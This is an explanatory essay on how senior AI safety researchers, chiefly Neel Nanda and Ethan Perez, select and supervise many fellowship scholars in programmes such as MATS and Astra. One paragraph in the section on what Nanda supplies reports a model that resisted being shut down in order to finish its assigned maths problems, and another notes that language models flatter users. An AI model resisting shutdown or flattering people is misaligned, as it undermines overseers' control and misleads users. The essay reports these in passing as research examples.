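# Can one senior researcher supervise many AI safety scholars?

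## The shortage of mentors and the case for supervising many scholars

AI safety researchers try to understand and reduce the harm that advanced AI systems could do. Many people enter the field through fellowship programmes, in which an experienced researcher, called a mentor, supervises them for a few months. Mentors usually have full-time jobs at AI companies or research nonprofits and see each junior researcher for about an hour a week. A few mentors take on eight or more people at once. They consider this one of the best uses of their time, but critics doubt that anyone can learn research, or have their mistakes caught, with so little attention.

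### Programmes and roles

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) has run since late 2021, mainly in Berkeley and London. By January 2026 it had supported over 500 junior researchers and more than 100 mentors, according to MATS (2026). Its participants, here called scholars, work full-time on a research project for 10 to 12 weeks. About three quarters then stay for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, in which they work more independently. In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year. The Astra Fellowship, at the Constellation research centre in Berkeley, is a similar programme that runs in person for five months (bruce, *Astra Fellowship*). Constellation offers each fellow a weekly meeting with a senior expert and another with a research manager.

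Both programmes group people into streams. At MATS, a stream is one mentor, or several working together, and the scholars they select and supervise in a cohort. The mentor advises on the research and usually has a large say in the choice of project. The scholar does the reading, coding, experiments and writing.

A former MATS research manager says the default mentor meeting is 30 minutes a week and is purely about research, covering what happened last week and what to do next. MATS tells applicants to expect at least an hour, and the descriptions mentors wrote for Summer 2026 are closer to that. Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind offers one hour a week in group meetings. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley, two to three hours is "not uncommon".

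A mentor's time goes further partly because research managers, who work for the programme, handle most of what the meeting leaves out. They track progress, help with stalled projects and grant applications, and hold scholars to their goals. They also help with career planning, quarrels between collaborators and poor sleep. In a MATS survey from the winter 2023–24 cohort, the median mentor reported that research management had let them accomplish 10% more.

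Large streams under a single mentor are unusual. MATS planned for 120 scholars and 100 mentors in Summer 2026, or 1.2 scholars per mentor. MATS's *Summer 2025* cohort had 98 scholars and 57 mentors, or 1.7 per mentor. Shared supervision makes these averages crude, but someone who supervises eight scholars alone has far more than the average. Still, the practice dates back to the start of the programme. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering what neural networks compute), recalled in The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* (2023) that the original MATS mentor, Evan Hubinger, took seven scholars and set aside his Fridays for them.

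### Why employers say supervision limits hiring

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. They were typically team leads, programme leads or founders at AI companies, safety nonprofits and businesses, think tanks, foundations and government bodies. Teichman reports that talented juniors were arriving faster than organisations could absorb them. Even organisations with money to hire had too few senior people to supervise new staff, and each senior person could take on only so many before quality fell.

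Employers responded by hiring people who needed almost no supervision, mostly experienced researchers able to set their own agenda. A bad hire would use up time they could not replace, so they trusted the word of a known colleague who had worked with the candidate over credentials, interviews or publications. The mentor bottleneck is the claim that a lack of people able to supervise limits the field's growth more than a lack of applicants does. It did not hold at some larger organisations, which could supervise more staff but could not hire them because of internal limits on headcount.

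Fellowships are meant to produce the trusted references that employers want. Yet employers complained that a three-month project is often too short to separate independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. This is a little surprising when scholars get only an hour of supervision a week, but the mentor may make the few decisions that matter in that hour, leaving the scholar's own judgement untested. Some employers wanted longer evaluations. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would screen four to five times as many candidates but produce less research.

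The interviewees also expected AI to change the work junior researchers do. Some teams at the leading AI companies already hand whole software features to AI agents. Senior engineers get more out of these tools because they notice bad design, while juniors often accept it and leave code that somebody has to rewrite. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical execution and more people with strategic judgement, skill at directing AI systems and research taste (judgement about which problems, experiments and directions are worth pursuing). If they are right, programmes will have to teach research taste, which takes the longest to learn.

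Teichman himself says that these are impressions, not measurements. MATS chose the organisations based on its own view of the field, one person did all the interviews and analysis, and few of the interviews concerned governance. Training scholars is also MATS's core work, and the write-up ends by asking for donations. When a reader asked how well the predictions in the write-up's 2024 predecessor had held up, the reply was that MATS had not expressly assessed them.

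Other reviews add less support than their number suggests. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026 and agreed that senior researchers able to mentor them were scarce. She relied heavily on Teichman's interviews for this, though she also cited research by BlueDot, a training organisation. She warned that, outside grantmaking, much of her evidence came from MATS and its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd. She also noted that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which a simple shortage of mentors would not explain.

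Admissions figures are firmer. For Summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants and 126 offers. Of the 189 applicants ranked by at least one stream, the 63 who got no offer went on a waiting list. Some of them were presumably good enough to take on, but a shortage of money or desks could have kept them out as easily as a shortage of mentors' time.

More people are willing to mentor than MATS accepts. For Summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors, about twice as many as took part, and MATS put its acceptance rate for mentors at 27% for Winter 2026. Kidd explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (January 2026) that MATS asks 20 to 40 leading researchers, strategists and heads of organisations to rate the candidates. He estimated that mentor applications were growing about 1.5-fold a year, roughly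 in step with scholar applications. The shortage is therefore of mentors whom this committee rates highly, and its size depends partly on how high a standard the committee sets.

Kidd also described the same pressure inside companies. An organisation that has grown fast asks whether a new person is worth the extra management. He believed that one manager on Anthropic's alignment team had 18 direct reports. One person can evidently supervise that many people at the top of the field, but those 18 had already passed a hiring bar that most scholars have not.

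### The leverage argument

If good mentors are scarce, one response is to give each of them more scholars. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in an interview recorded in July 2025 that he could have "so much more impact" by making 10 to 20 other researchers better. The argument for supervising many scholars holds only if four things are true. Research taste must be slow to learn but quick to apply. Scholars must be able to do the remaining work. Their gain must exceed what the mentor would have produced in the same hours. Finally, the guidance they would have had without this mentor must be worse.

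**Research taste is slow to learn but quick to apply.** Nanda explains why in *My Research Process* (2025). People learn fast when feedback comes fast, and an experiment can give an answer within hours or days. But it may take months to find out whether a research idea was good, so newcomers see few examples and learn slowly. A mentor who has seen many projects succeed and fail can say in minutes that a direction looks like a dead end. Scholars can also learn from the mentor's verdict by predicting it beforehand and, if they were wrong, working out why.

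A mentor's quick judgment may still be wrong. Nanda warns that intuitions are poorly calibrated, that researchers tend to feel conviction long before their intuitions are correct, and that taste often transfers badly between fields. Streams built around a mentor's own research agenda avoid much of the last problem. They help less with a problem caused by short meetings, in which the mentor mostly hears the scholar's account of an experiment and has little time to look at the code or data. If the scholar has missed a bug, the result will look clean to the mentor too.

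In 2023, when he was supervising nine scholars, Nanda told The Inside View that two hours a week of his time per project was producing great research, because the scholars were competent and worked mostly on their own. But employers say they cannot take on juniors because juniors need so much supervision. If an hour or two a week is enough, supervision should limit hiring much less than they suggest.

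Selection explains part of the difference, since MATS made offers to about 6% of applicants for Summer 2026. Research managers also do some of a line manager's work. An employer risks more, because a bad hire may stay for years, while a scholar's project ends after twelve weeks. These replies narrow the claim, which may well hold for strong applicants on carefully scoped projects with staff support but not for junior researchers in general. Scholars can also now get further between meetings with the help of AI tools. In the same July 2025 interview, Nanda told Wiblin that language models performed at about a junior's level in many domains and made it much easier to enter a field, and the models have improved a great deal since.

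**The gain exceeds the mentor's own lost work.** This is harder to establish, because the people who give the most valuable advice also tend to do the most valuable research. Mentoring also takes time from hiring, reviewing grants and running a team. The loss may grow if AI agents can carry out a senior researcher's ideas directly, because the researcher could spend the same hours instructing agents.

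Nanda said in 2023 that mentoring, which he did in the evenings, had been little burden and had taught him a lot about advising research and leading a team. He expected these skills to help him take on a larger role at DeepMind. He added that he might find mentoring nine scholars relaxing simply because he is extroverted. This matters because the mentors who speak up for large groups are likely to be the ones who enjoy them. Senior researchers may also supervise badly. Nanda told Wiblin that managing people is a very different skill from research, and that the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst because they are so busy.

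**The scholars' alternative was worse guidance.** Kidd argues that a programme like MATS should be compared with what a junior researcher would otherwise do, which is apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor there. He writes that many rejected applicants are proficient researchers or engineers who can find nothing better. But the applicants who get in are the most likely to have found another good place, and there are now many fellowships to choose from.

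Nanda himself gives a stronger reason for doubt. He advises people who want mentorship to write to less famous researchers, such as someone who joined his team in the last six months, because they have more time and can often mentor a newcomer quite well. A scholar may therefore be choosing between one hour with a famous researcher and three with a capable but less experienced one. The famous researcher can offer a reference that employers trust, which Teichman's interviewees cared about more than almost anything else. Such a reference helps the scholar a great deal but helps the field less, because when jobs are few it mostly affects who gets them.

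### A break-even sum

A rough sum gives an idea of how large the scholars' gain has to be. Every value in it is an assumption. Eight scholars who each work 40 hours a week supply 320 hours. Let a scholar's hour be worth a fifth of the mentor's, so that the group produces as much as 64 hours of the mentor's own work. The mentor spends 6 hours a week on them, which is what four pairs take at an hour and a half each, the schedule Nanda has used. Supervision pays when

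gain in scholars' output > mentor hours ÷ (scholar hours × relative value of a scholar's hour)

That gives 6 ÷ 64, or about 9%. Messages and the selection of scholars take time as well, and if they bring the mentor's week to 10 hours the threshold rises to about 16%. It moves a good deal with the value of a scholar's hour, which nobody has measured:

| Scholar's hour relative to mentor's | Gain needed at 6 mentor hours | Gain needed at 10 mentor hours |
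|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 9% | 16% |
| One tenth | 19% | 31% |
| One twentieth | 38% | 63% |

The improvement needed in the top row is fairly small. Suppose one of the eight scholars would have spent the whole programme on a project that came to nothing, and the mentor steers this scholar to a project as productive as the others. Seven useful projects become eight, a gain of about 14%, which is enough to justify 6 hours a week but not quite 10. In the bottom row, the mentor would have to improve the work of nearly every scholar.

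A mentor's contribution counts only to the extent that it exceeds what other available guidance would have achieved. If a less senior supervisor would have raised the scholars' output by 10%, a mentor who spends 6 hours has to raise it by about 19%. This calculation also ignores the programme's costs and any improvements in the scholars' later work, which could easily be the largest benefit. Constellation pays each Astra fellow $8,400 a month and budgets about another $15,000 a month in computing for each one doing empirical research. A funder deciding whether to pay for another place therefore needs a larger gain than a mentor deciding whether to fill it.

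The number of scholars doesn't change the threshold if each gets the same share of the mentor's time. One scholar who takes 45 minutes a week must improve by the same 9% as eight who take 6 hours between them. By this arithmetic, short meetings are better, and large groups are better only if the eighth scholar is nearly as able as the first and the mentor is still thinking clearly in the last meeting of the week.

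## How Neel Nanda selects and supervises his scholars

Nanda takes on eight new scholars about every six months. He told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that he could supervise that many in roughly one evening a week. He can do this because he picks people who need little help from him. Before he agrees to meet anyone weekly, he has seen them do about 12 hours of research alone and two weeks with a partner.

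Nanda described each stage of the application round that opened in August 2025 for MATS's Winter 2026 cohort. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced the same selection process for the next round.

| Stage | Winter 2026 round | Summer 2026 round |
|---|---|---|
| Applications due | 29 August 2025 | 23 December 2025 |
| Exploration phase, about 32 people | 29 September to 31 October 2025 | 2 February to 6 March 2026 |
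| Decisions on the research phase | 6 November 2025 | Mid-March 2026 |
| Research phase, about 8 people | 5 January to 27 March 2026 | 1 June to 21 August 2026 |

MATS opens applications for Nanda's stream before the others to leave time for the online exploration phase, when candidates learn, work in pairs and compete for places. Because of this early start, the summer exploration phase fell in the middle of the winter scholars' projects, and for five weeks Nanda had about 32 candidates as well as his eight scholars. His one evening a week covers only meetings with the eight scholars.

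### The application task

Applicants choose a problem in mechanistic interpretability, work on it for about 12 hours and send Nanda a write-up. They may take up to 20 hours, plus two more for an executive summary, and may study the field beforehand for as long as they like. Nanda publishes a list of suggested problems but lets applicants decide, because choosing well is part of what he wants to assess. His ideal application teaches him something new. The applicant proposes a hypothesis about a model, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains clearly what the evidence supports.

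Other MATS streams select scholars differently. For Winter 2027, MATS gave applicants a 20-minute reasoning test, and those who reached its empirical work test spent three to five hours coding. Mentors then reviewed the remaining applications, often adding their own interviews and work tests. Nanda holds no interviews. MATS also forbids applicants from using a language model to write any part of an application unless a task allows it, whereas Nanda strongly recommends using one. He wants to know how well people do research with the tools they would really use, though he rejects write-ups that read like careless AI output.

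The task helps him find people whose CVs would not stand out. Nanda reported in August 2025 that five of his eight scholars had started with minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability. His four most recent cohorts included nine current or recent PhD students in machine learning, seven undergraduates, five former software engineers and two quantitative traders.

Selecting scholars this way also puts most of the work on the applicants. If Nanda spent 15 minutes on each write-up, a hundred applications would take him 25 hours, about as long as four weeks of meetings with his scholars. The applicants would spend at least 1,200 hours in total. Nanda acknowledges that this is a lot to ask and says he designed the task to be useful practice even for those he rejects.

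As AI agents improve, polished experiments become weaker evidence of an applicant's own technical skill. This may matter less to Nanda than to an employer hiring programmers, since he also looks at whether applicants choose good questions and are honest about their doubts in the answers. But an agent can help with those too, and a reader cannot fully separate the applicant's judgement from the model's in a written report.

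### The exploration phase

About 32 applicants go on to five weeks of paid online work. For the first three weeks they work part-time, reading papers, attending talks and doing projects that last a few days with other candidates. For the last two weeks they work full-time in pairs on a research sprint. Nanda then chooses about eight people, largely based on the quality of their sprint projects.

The sprint lets Nanda see how candidates work with a partner and what they do when an idea they have pursued fails, which he can't see in a 12-hour task. The three weeks of preparation also give newcomers a chance to catch up. But he can't tell from a joint project who had the good ideas, so a candidate may look better or worse than they are because of their partner.

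Candidates get opportunities and advice but little individual supervision. Meeting each of the 16 pairs for 90 minutes a week would take Nanda 24 hours. He warns applicants that there is only one of him for more than 30 candidates, and that they will have to decide for themselves how to spend their time. Limiting supervision saves him time and tests whether candidates can work without him. Nanda says this suits some people badly. Those with full-time jobs may struggle to take part, and some candidates find the competition very stressful. Most events fall between 5pm and 8pm UK time, which is awkward for anyone in Asia.

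The winter 2023–24 cohort had an earlier version of this phase. Candidates for Nanda's stream followed a month-long remote curriculum that ended in a sprint, and MATS reported that the sprint informed decisions about who could continue. Other mentors can also use the results. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, Arthur Conmy, a former scholar of Nanda's who now works for him at Google DeepMind, interviews sprint participants whom Nanda cannot take.

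It is hard to say whether the sprint picks better researchers than the usual tests. Nanda calls his assessments "super noisy". *MATS fellow selection*, a statistical analysis of the programme's admissions data, excludes his stream from its stream-by-stream results because he runs a parallel process. The best evidence would come from comparing the later work of candidates just above and just below his cut-off, but with eight places a round, collecting enough cases would take years.

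### Four pairs and one evening a week

The research phase is a 12-week, full-time programme in Berkeley. The eight scholars form four pairs, and each pair writes one paper. Nanda meets each pair for 90 minutes a week and gives some help on Slack.

The four meetings take Nanda 6 hours a week, or 72 hours over the phase, of which each pair gets 18. Both partners attend the full 90 minutes, and nearly everything he says about the paper concerns them both, so counting only 45 minutes a week for each would understate the attention they get. Meeting all eight scholars separately for 90 minutes would take him 12 hours a week. Pairing halves that, and each scholar still spends more time in meetings with him than the hour MATS tells applicants to expect.

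The meetings are still a very small part of the project. Two scholars each working 40 hours a week put in a combined 960 hours over 12 weeks, about 53 hours for every hour they spend with Nanda. A pair that takes a wrong approach just after a meeting can lose 80 hours of work before the next one.

Nanda arrived at this system gradually. In 2023, when he was mentoring nine people, he told The Inside View that he was fairly but not extremely hands-off. He held weekly check-ins, suggested experiments and helped people who were stuck. He now schedules 90 minutes a week per project instead of two hours. Having fewer projects saves more time than shortening the meetings. Nine separate projects at two hours each would take 18 hours a week, while four paired projects at 90 minutes each would take six.

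Nanda probably spends more time than the schedule shows. The interviewer in 2023 had heard from others that a one-hour call with him at the end of the day tended to last two hours.

### What he supplies and what he leaves to scholars

Nanda spends the meetings on decisions that call for research taste. He helps a pair choose a problem, tells them when a line of work looks like a dead end, and helps them rank the remaining directions. He also suggests experiments that would distinguish between competing explanations, and points out papers, techniques and standard comparisons they have missed. Some scholars also benefit from having to report to someone each week. Nanda describes this part of his role as being a light-touch manager who offers validation, clarity and accountability.

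Much of what he adds is scepticism. In an interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he gave an example of how a supervisor can question a result without opening the code. Researchers in David Bau's group edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When they asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, which suggested that they had replaced the old fact with a new one. But they might have added an association with Rome so strong that it overrode Paris. Later work supported this explanation by showing that if a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer Rome. An experienced supervisor can think of the alternative explanation, and perhaps of the Obama question, while the scholar is still describing the experiment.

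Another example shows that a supervisor's instinct can be wrong. Nanda wanted to investigate a model that seemed to resist being shut down, because he thought the behaviour might be a real danger sign. His manager thought it was boring. A colleague read the reasoning the model had written out before acting and found that it was trying to finish the maths problems it had been given. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the task, it stopped resisting. Nanda concluded that he had been wrong. He had chosen the question, but answering it took careful work by the person running the experiments.

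Nanda leaves the daily work to his scholars, along with most of the small decisions between meetings. He says he has no time to write code for them, and he tries to select people who already have reasonable judgement and can work on their own. By his account, past scholars have praised his criticism of results, his ideas and his interest in their projects, but also found that he expects independence and can be blunt.

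### Guides and language models in place of mentor time

Nanda has published much of what a supervisor has to explain to every newcomer. His guide to entering the field recommends at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks of small projects lasting one to five days each, and then sprints of one or two weeks. It advises researchers to review each sprint and then move to another problem unless the work is going very well. The exploration phase follows a similar order, so candidates who have used the guide have already practised much of what they will need.

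He also gives researchers ways to supervise themselves. He told 80,000 Hours that in the early, open-ended part of a project, they should ask every day or two whether they have learned anything, and consider changing tools if they have not. A scholar who does this can notice a stalled project several days before the next check-in. He suggests practising research taste by reading only the introduction of a paper, predicting its methods and main results, and comparing the predictions with the rest of the paper. The comparison takes about an hour and does not require a mentor.

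Recorded explanations save time in the same way, because Nanda can give the same recording to every new cohort. He told The Inside View that his first video walkthrough of a paper took three hours of unrehearsed talking. Several people later told him that the paper had made no sense to them until they watched the video.

Nanda directs people to language models for questions that a recording cannot answer. He has compiled a file of about 600,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) that contains key papers, tutorials and the source code of common software libraries. Candidates load it into a model and ask about whatever they don't understand. He also recommends using models to find related work, set exercises on a paper and identify gaps in a research plan.

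Because language models tend to flatter the person asking, Nanda advises scholars to present their own work as somebody else's and ask for harsh criticism. They can also give one model's answer to another and ask it to find the mistakes. This sometimes produces objections to things that are correct, but Nanda thinks too many objections are better than too few. The scholar still has to judge which objections are sound, which requires some of the scepticism that newcomers are there to learn.

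These tools replace some parts of supervision better than others. A model can find an overlooked paper or criticise a draft at any hour, so scholars need not spend the weekly meeting on either. But it cannot vouch for a scholar to an employer, and many people work harder for a mentor they want to impress. Nanda warned in September 2025 that his advice about models would soon go out of date, and scholars can probably now leave to models some of the decisions about strategy and experimental design that they used to need him for.

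### Scholars who stay on

The schedule of four pairs assumes that one cohort leaves before the next arrives. In July 2025 Nanda had about 16 scholars because, he said, he was "not very good at getting the people to move on", which he acknowledged was a problem. His scholars can extend their stay by three to 12 months to finish their paper and sometimes write another. MATS reports that, across the programme, roughly 80% of those who applied for an extension in recent cohorts got one.

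The number of scholars he has depends on how long they stay as well as on how many he admits:

average number of scholars = scholars admitted per month × average stay in months

Nanda takes on eight new scholars every six months. If they all left after the three-month research phase, he would have eight during each phase and none between phases, an average of four. If they stayed for a year on average, he would have 16 at all times. Supervising those 16 in pairs, at 90 minutes a week per pair, would take him 12 hours a week.

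He probably spends less than that. MATS's review of the spring 2024 extension found that mentors were less engaged during extensions and expected more independence, which made research managers more helpful. Less supervision is reasonable for scholars who have already learned a lot from him, but many of them finish their papers during the extension, and a less engaged mentor may miss a problem that appears only in the final results. Nanda has also helped some candidates who didn't get into the research phase turn their sprint projects into papers, which is work the schedule doesn't include.

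He could limit the load by setting a firm date for his last meeting with each pair, or by admitting fewer people while earlier scholars remain. But he has shown little sign of wanting a smaller stream. MATS's current description of the stream, *Neel Nanda*, gives a total of about 60 scholars so far and describes him as "excited to take on even more".

### Errors that a weekly meeting can miss

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he often doesn't read his scholars' code: "I just hope it's not full of bugs." The weekly meeting is better for catching errors of reasoning. If a pair reports that changing part of a model altered its behaviour, he can ask whether changing a random part has the same effect. He could more easily miss a coding error, such as putting conversations in the wrong format. Openly available language models need different formats, and Nanda warns in his guide that the wrong one may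 degrade a model only slightly while corrupting the results. A pair that made this mistake could bring him a plausible graph of a model that wasn't working properly.

When scholars work in pairs, each partner knows the code well enough that they can find such a mistake. Pairing helps most when the partners read each other's work, or when one of them repeats the main experiment without copying the other's code. It helps much less if they divide the project to save time, because each then relies on results that only the other has checked. Partners may also share a misunderstanding, and both want the paper to succeed.

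Selection helps too, because Nanda looks for people who doubt their own results. But he also rewards applications that surprise him, even though he warns newcomers that the more exciting a result is, the more likely it is to be false. Among many 12-hour projects, some of the most surprising findings will come from bugs, so an applicant who made an interesting mistake could outrank one who carefully showed that nothing unusual was happening. The sprint reduces this risk by giving Nanda a second, longer piece of work to judge, though candidates compete there too on how good their findings look.

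Even a low error rate matters when one person supervises many papers. If one paper in ten had a serious undetected bug, a mentor with four papers per cohort would have about a one-in-three chance of putting his name on at least one flawed paper in each cohort. The one-in-ten rate is only an assumption, but the chance rises with every project he adds.

A mistake of interpretation may also have got through in one of Nanda's early MATS papers. He, Bilal Chughtai and Lawrence Chan studied small neural networks that had learned to combine permutations (rearrangements of a set of objects). They concluded that the networks represented each permutation as a matrix, much like a rotation or reflection of a geometric shape, and multiplied the matrices. Later research suggested that this account might be completely wrong. When Nanda discussed this with The Inside View in 2023, he had not yet read the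 rebuttal and had left Chughtai to check whether it was right.

Nanda knew this subject unusually well because he had worked out how a similar network performed modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock). If the rebuttal was right, his expertise did not prevent the mistake, and other researchers found it only after publication. A busy mentor may also be slow to deal with such criticism, because they are already supervising the next cohort's projects in the same evenings.

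A stream of four pairs could check more of its work without using more of the mentor's time. Each pair could spend two days before submission trying to reproduce another pair's main result from its written description. This would take about 32 of a pair's 960 working hours, or 3%. It would catch many coding errors but would be less likely to catch a mistaken interpretation that all four pairs had learned from the same mentor.

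## How Ethan Perez and the Anthropic mentors share the work

Ethan Perez leads a safety research team at Anthropic and has supervised more people at once than Nanda admits in a cohort. His written rules require scholars to report often and to prepare for meetings so that he can give advice quickly. More experienced researchers have helped him with individual projects, and he now shares a MATS stream with ten other Anthropic mentors.

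### Eleven people on four projects

The clearest count of Perez's scholars comes from *4 different projects*, his 2023 request for computing money on Manifund, a site where donors fund research. It listed four projects with 11 full-time collaborators, eight from MATS and three from universities. By October, two projects had led to conference submissions, three were under way, and the remaining computing money would last about six weeks. A separate grant of $425,800 from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, supported a plan for Perez to hire and supervise four engineers.

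As with Nanda's pairs, putting several people on each project saved Perez time. According to MATS's *Aligning Language Models*, an early description of his stream, each project would have two to four full-time researchers and usually a more experienced co-advisor who was closely involved. Perez gave feedback mainly in weekly project meetings, so the co-advisor could presumably handle problems between meetings.

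Perez also saved time on selection. Applicants answered 12 short questions and then took a coding test of up to 90 minutes, far less than Nanda's 12-hour task. They chose from projects he had already planned. He accepted applications only from people who were at least 25% likely to want to continue full-time after MATS, typically for another four to six months. When a scholar leaves after two months, the mentor loses most of the benefit of training them and has to start again with somebody new.

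At Perez's suggestion, MATS paid an outside company to test applicants' programming for its winter 2023–24 cohort. Of the scholars accepted, 40% had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. But MATS could afford tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors still had to read every application to decide who should take the test.

### The rules for a project

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), Perez published the default rules for most projects he supervises outside Anthropic. He wrote them for junior researchers and lets people who have led two or more papers work more independently.

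Each project has its own Slack channel. After every full day of work, scholars post what they last worked on, what they plan to do next and anything blocking them. Perez skims the updates and may not answer. Without them, he would have to wait for the weekly meeting to find out that somebody was wasting time. A pair of Nanda's scholars can lose 80 hours between meetings, but if somebody spots the mistake in the first daily update, a pair loses about 16. Other people on the project read the same channel and can also point out the mistake.

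Perez asks scholars to include the full background in their messages because he is involved in many projects and forgets the details. If a message leaves out one or two facts about how they ran an experiment, he may not be able to interpret the result. He may then not see the clarification for another 12 hours or more.

At the weekly group meeting, scholars present their results on slides and decide what to discuss. *Tips On Empirical Research Slides* is by two former MATS scholars, James Chua, who worked under the researcher Owain Evans, and John Hughes, who worked under Perez. It recommends starting with a reminder of the last meeting and an agenda in order of importance, then showing results with error bars and the exact prompt given to the model. The error bars and prompt help with one of the main weaknesses of short meetings, because they let the mentor examine the experiment as well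 as the scholar's account of it.

Good slides took the scholars one to two days to make at first, and still took half a day with practice. One reader objected that a scholar should not waste an hour to save the audience five minutes. If a scholar's hour is worth a fifth of the mentor's, as in the first row of the break-even table, half a day of preparation has to save the mentor about 48 minutes, which is hardly possible in a one-hour meeting. The better reason to make slides is that doing so improves the work. It showed the scholars where they needed more samples or had left out a control experiment.

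Scholars also bring a ranked list of next steps. Perez argues that others in the meeting can rank proposals more easily than invent them, especially since they know less about the project than the scholar running the experiments. The scholar can compare their ranking with his, which is good practice in research taste. In the best case, Perez only has to approve the list.

A mentor who uses ranked lists still has to spend part of the meeting asking what is missing, because the best idea may not be on the list. In *How I select alignment research projects*, a 2024 interview, Perez recalled searching large datasets for hard questions as an intern at DeepMind. A colleague suggested getting a language model to write the questions, and the whole project changed direction that week. Someone who had only ranked his existing options would not have helped nearly as much.

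Perez also wants a one-to-one meeting at least every four weeks, even if the scholar has nothing to discuss. Scholars may never mention a quarrel with a collaborator or a loss of motivation in front of the group. Full-time scholars should also meet with collaborators without him at least once a week, and many teams meet more often. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (Hughes and Perez, 2025) describes short daily meetings as essential for agreeing on priorities.

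These rules would have made a group the size of Perez's in 2023 manageable. If he met each of the four projects for an hour a week and each of the 11 people alone for half an hour every four weeks, he would spend about 5.4 hours a week in meetings, slightly less than Nanda spends on his four pairs. Meeting each person for an hour a week would take 11 hours. Perez's actual load would be higher than 5.4 hours, because that figure leaves out Slack and any extra meetings that scholars book.

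### Scholars have to ask for help

Perez warns that he may take one to seven days to answer a message. A reply after seven days comes too late to prevent a wasted week, so the daily updates work best if a co-advisor or another scholar also reads them. For anything urgent, scholars can book time on his calendar whenever they think it would be useful.

Perez says people have basically never booked too many meetings with him and that the usual mistake is to book too few. One of his Astra fellows agreed in a comment on the post, adding that collaborators from MATS and Astra tended to underestimate the value of telling him more.

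Some of the supervision Perez offers therefore goes unused, even though mentors' time is supposed to be scarce. But his schedule may depend on this. If all 11 people had booked one extra hour a week, his meetings would have taken about 16 hours instead of five. The people who don't book extra meetings may not be the ones who are doing well, since a scholar who is stuck may be too embarrassed to ask a well-known researcher for more time. Perez says that when people don't tell him how they are doing, he puts a lot of effort into guessing, often without success.

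Arthur Conmy takes more of this on himself. According to MATS, he fairly often arranges extra meetings to check on his scholars, beyond the weekly group hour. He also enjoys steering projects closely and finds that easier than teaching someone to work fast. This takes more of the mentor's time, but scholars don't have to admit to a problem before anyone looks for it. Another MATS mentor, who works on AI control, usually answers questions within two days. Perez could copy part of Conmy's approach with little effort by scheduling the four-weekly meetings himself.

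### Who does well under these rules

Perez gives rough weights to the qualities of his strongest collaborators:

| Weight | Quality | What a very strong collaborator does |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Implementation speed | Reports the next day whether an agreed idea worked |
| 25% | Getting things to work | Finds out why something failed, fixes it and chooses good next steps alone |
| 10% | Day-to-day direction | Proposes better next steps than Perez would |
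| 10% | High-level direction | Finds important questions and tests new ideas without waiting for permission |
| 5% | Communication | Presents results that others understand quickly |
| 5% | Other | Helps teammates, accepts feedback and is open about problems |

Execution, meaning getting ideas to work quickly, counts for 70% and direction for 20%. These weights apply to highly experimental research on language models, excluding interpretability, and they vary with a person's role. Perez gives execution even more weight for people new to research because he often sets their direction himself.

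Scholars who work fast get more out of a weekly meeting, because ten finished experiments give the mentor much more to react to than a plan does. Perez thinks even an hour should feel too short for all the results. This pace is possible in his field, where he treats an experiment that takes more than a day as a warning sign because the scholar can't run it overnight. A weekly meeting would be less useful in theoretical work, or where each experiment takes weeks.

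Scholars need good judgment as well as speed, because working fast in the wrong direction only wastes more computing. Several of the qualities in the table are about making good decisions alone. Perez believes most people can reach a good to great level on these criteria with six to 18 months of practice. A research phase lasts about three months at most, so many scholars will finish it before they are as independent as this kind of supervision requires. Until then, they rely on a well-chosen project and on the people around them.

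He also advises junior researchers against splitting their time between projects. He estimates that someone who spends 20 hours a week on their first project contributes close to nothing, because keeping up with the code, papers and meetings takes most of that time. A mentor with four projects has a similar problem, and the reminders and full background in scholars' messages can only partly solve it.

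When Perez chooses the projects, the value of his scholars' work depends on how well he chooses. He often starts from what seems quick to try and what other people are discussing. One commenter on the 2024 interview thought this method would produce mediocre projects that somebody else would have done anyway. Perez replied that people who don't like his research should ignore his advice on choosing projects. He thinks too few people are working on some promising research agendas, and that a fast team could double the amount of good work on one of them. If the commenter is right, supervising 11 people instead of three mostly produces more work of little value.

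The weight given to implementation speed may also need to change if employers are right that AI will take over much of the technical execution. Hughes and Perez already considered AI coding tools essential in January 2025.

### Eleven mentors and one application

Perez now mentors at MATS as part of a shared stream. In November 2026, MATS's *Anthropic* page listed 11 mentors, all of them at Anthropic. Applicants apply once, and all 11 mentors consider them. The programme opens with a session where researchers pitch projects, and scholars can pitch their own. Scholars then have about a week to try projects before stating their preferences. They start on their assigned project in week two, and whoever pitched it becomes the primary mentor. Other mentors can join as co-mentors.

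The primary mentor makes the main decisions and is the person scholars go to first for advice. Co-mentors come to meetings when needed, and some are as involved as the primary mentor. Each project has a weekly meeting with its mentors, and some teams also meet daily on their own.

The stream grew out of MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*, which at first had 13 mentors, two of them from OpenAI. MATS later listed 13 mentors under the same name, all from Anthropic. By November 2026 the stream had a new name and two of those 13 were no longer listed. In the joint stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and other organisations pitched projects, so a scholar could have a primary mentor who wasn't on the list.

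Earlier, for MATS's seventh cohort, Perez and several other Anthropic mentors had given their scholars a shared collection of code, including a template for starting a project. New scholars could copy the template instead of asking a mentor how to set up an experiment. Nanda gave his own scholars the accompanying guide but noted that not all of it applied to interpretability, where experiments are often much shorter.

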